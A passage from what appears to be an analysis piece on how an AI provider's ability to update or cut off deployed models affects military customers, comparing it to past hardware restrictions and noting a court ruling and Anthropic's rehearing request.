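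That ability also let Anthropic repair Fable 5 in June. A provider that can fix a safeguard for every customer at once can also add a new one, or cut off a customer in the middle of an operation. The recall showed how quickly this can happen, although the government caused it. People who owned a DVD player or a graphics card didn't have to worry that the maker would switch it off.

An army can avoid this risk by running an open-weight model on its own computers, but then it has to find and fix the model's faults itself. A contract could also reduce the risk, for example by requiring long notice before any change. Anthropic's critics might answer that such a contract offers little protection in a war if the company keeps the technical means to break it.

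The older cases suggest that a restriction lasts as long as a sponsor wants it and can influence the maker. Anthropic is both the maker and the sponsor here, as Nvidia was for its mining limiter. The ruling did not order Anthropic to remove its two limits, but it made them more expensive to keep, since other customers may also hesitate to buy from a company with such a designation. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.
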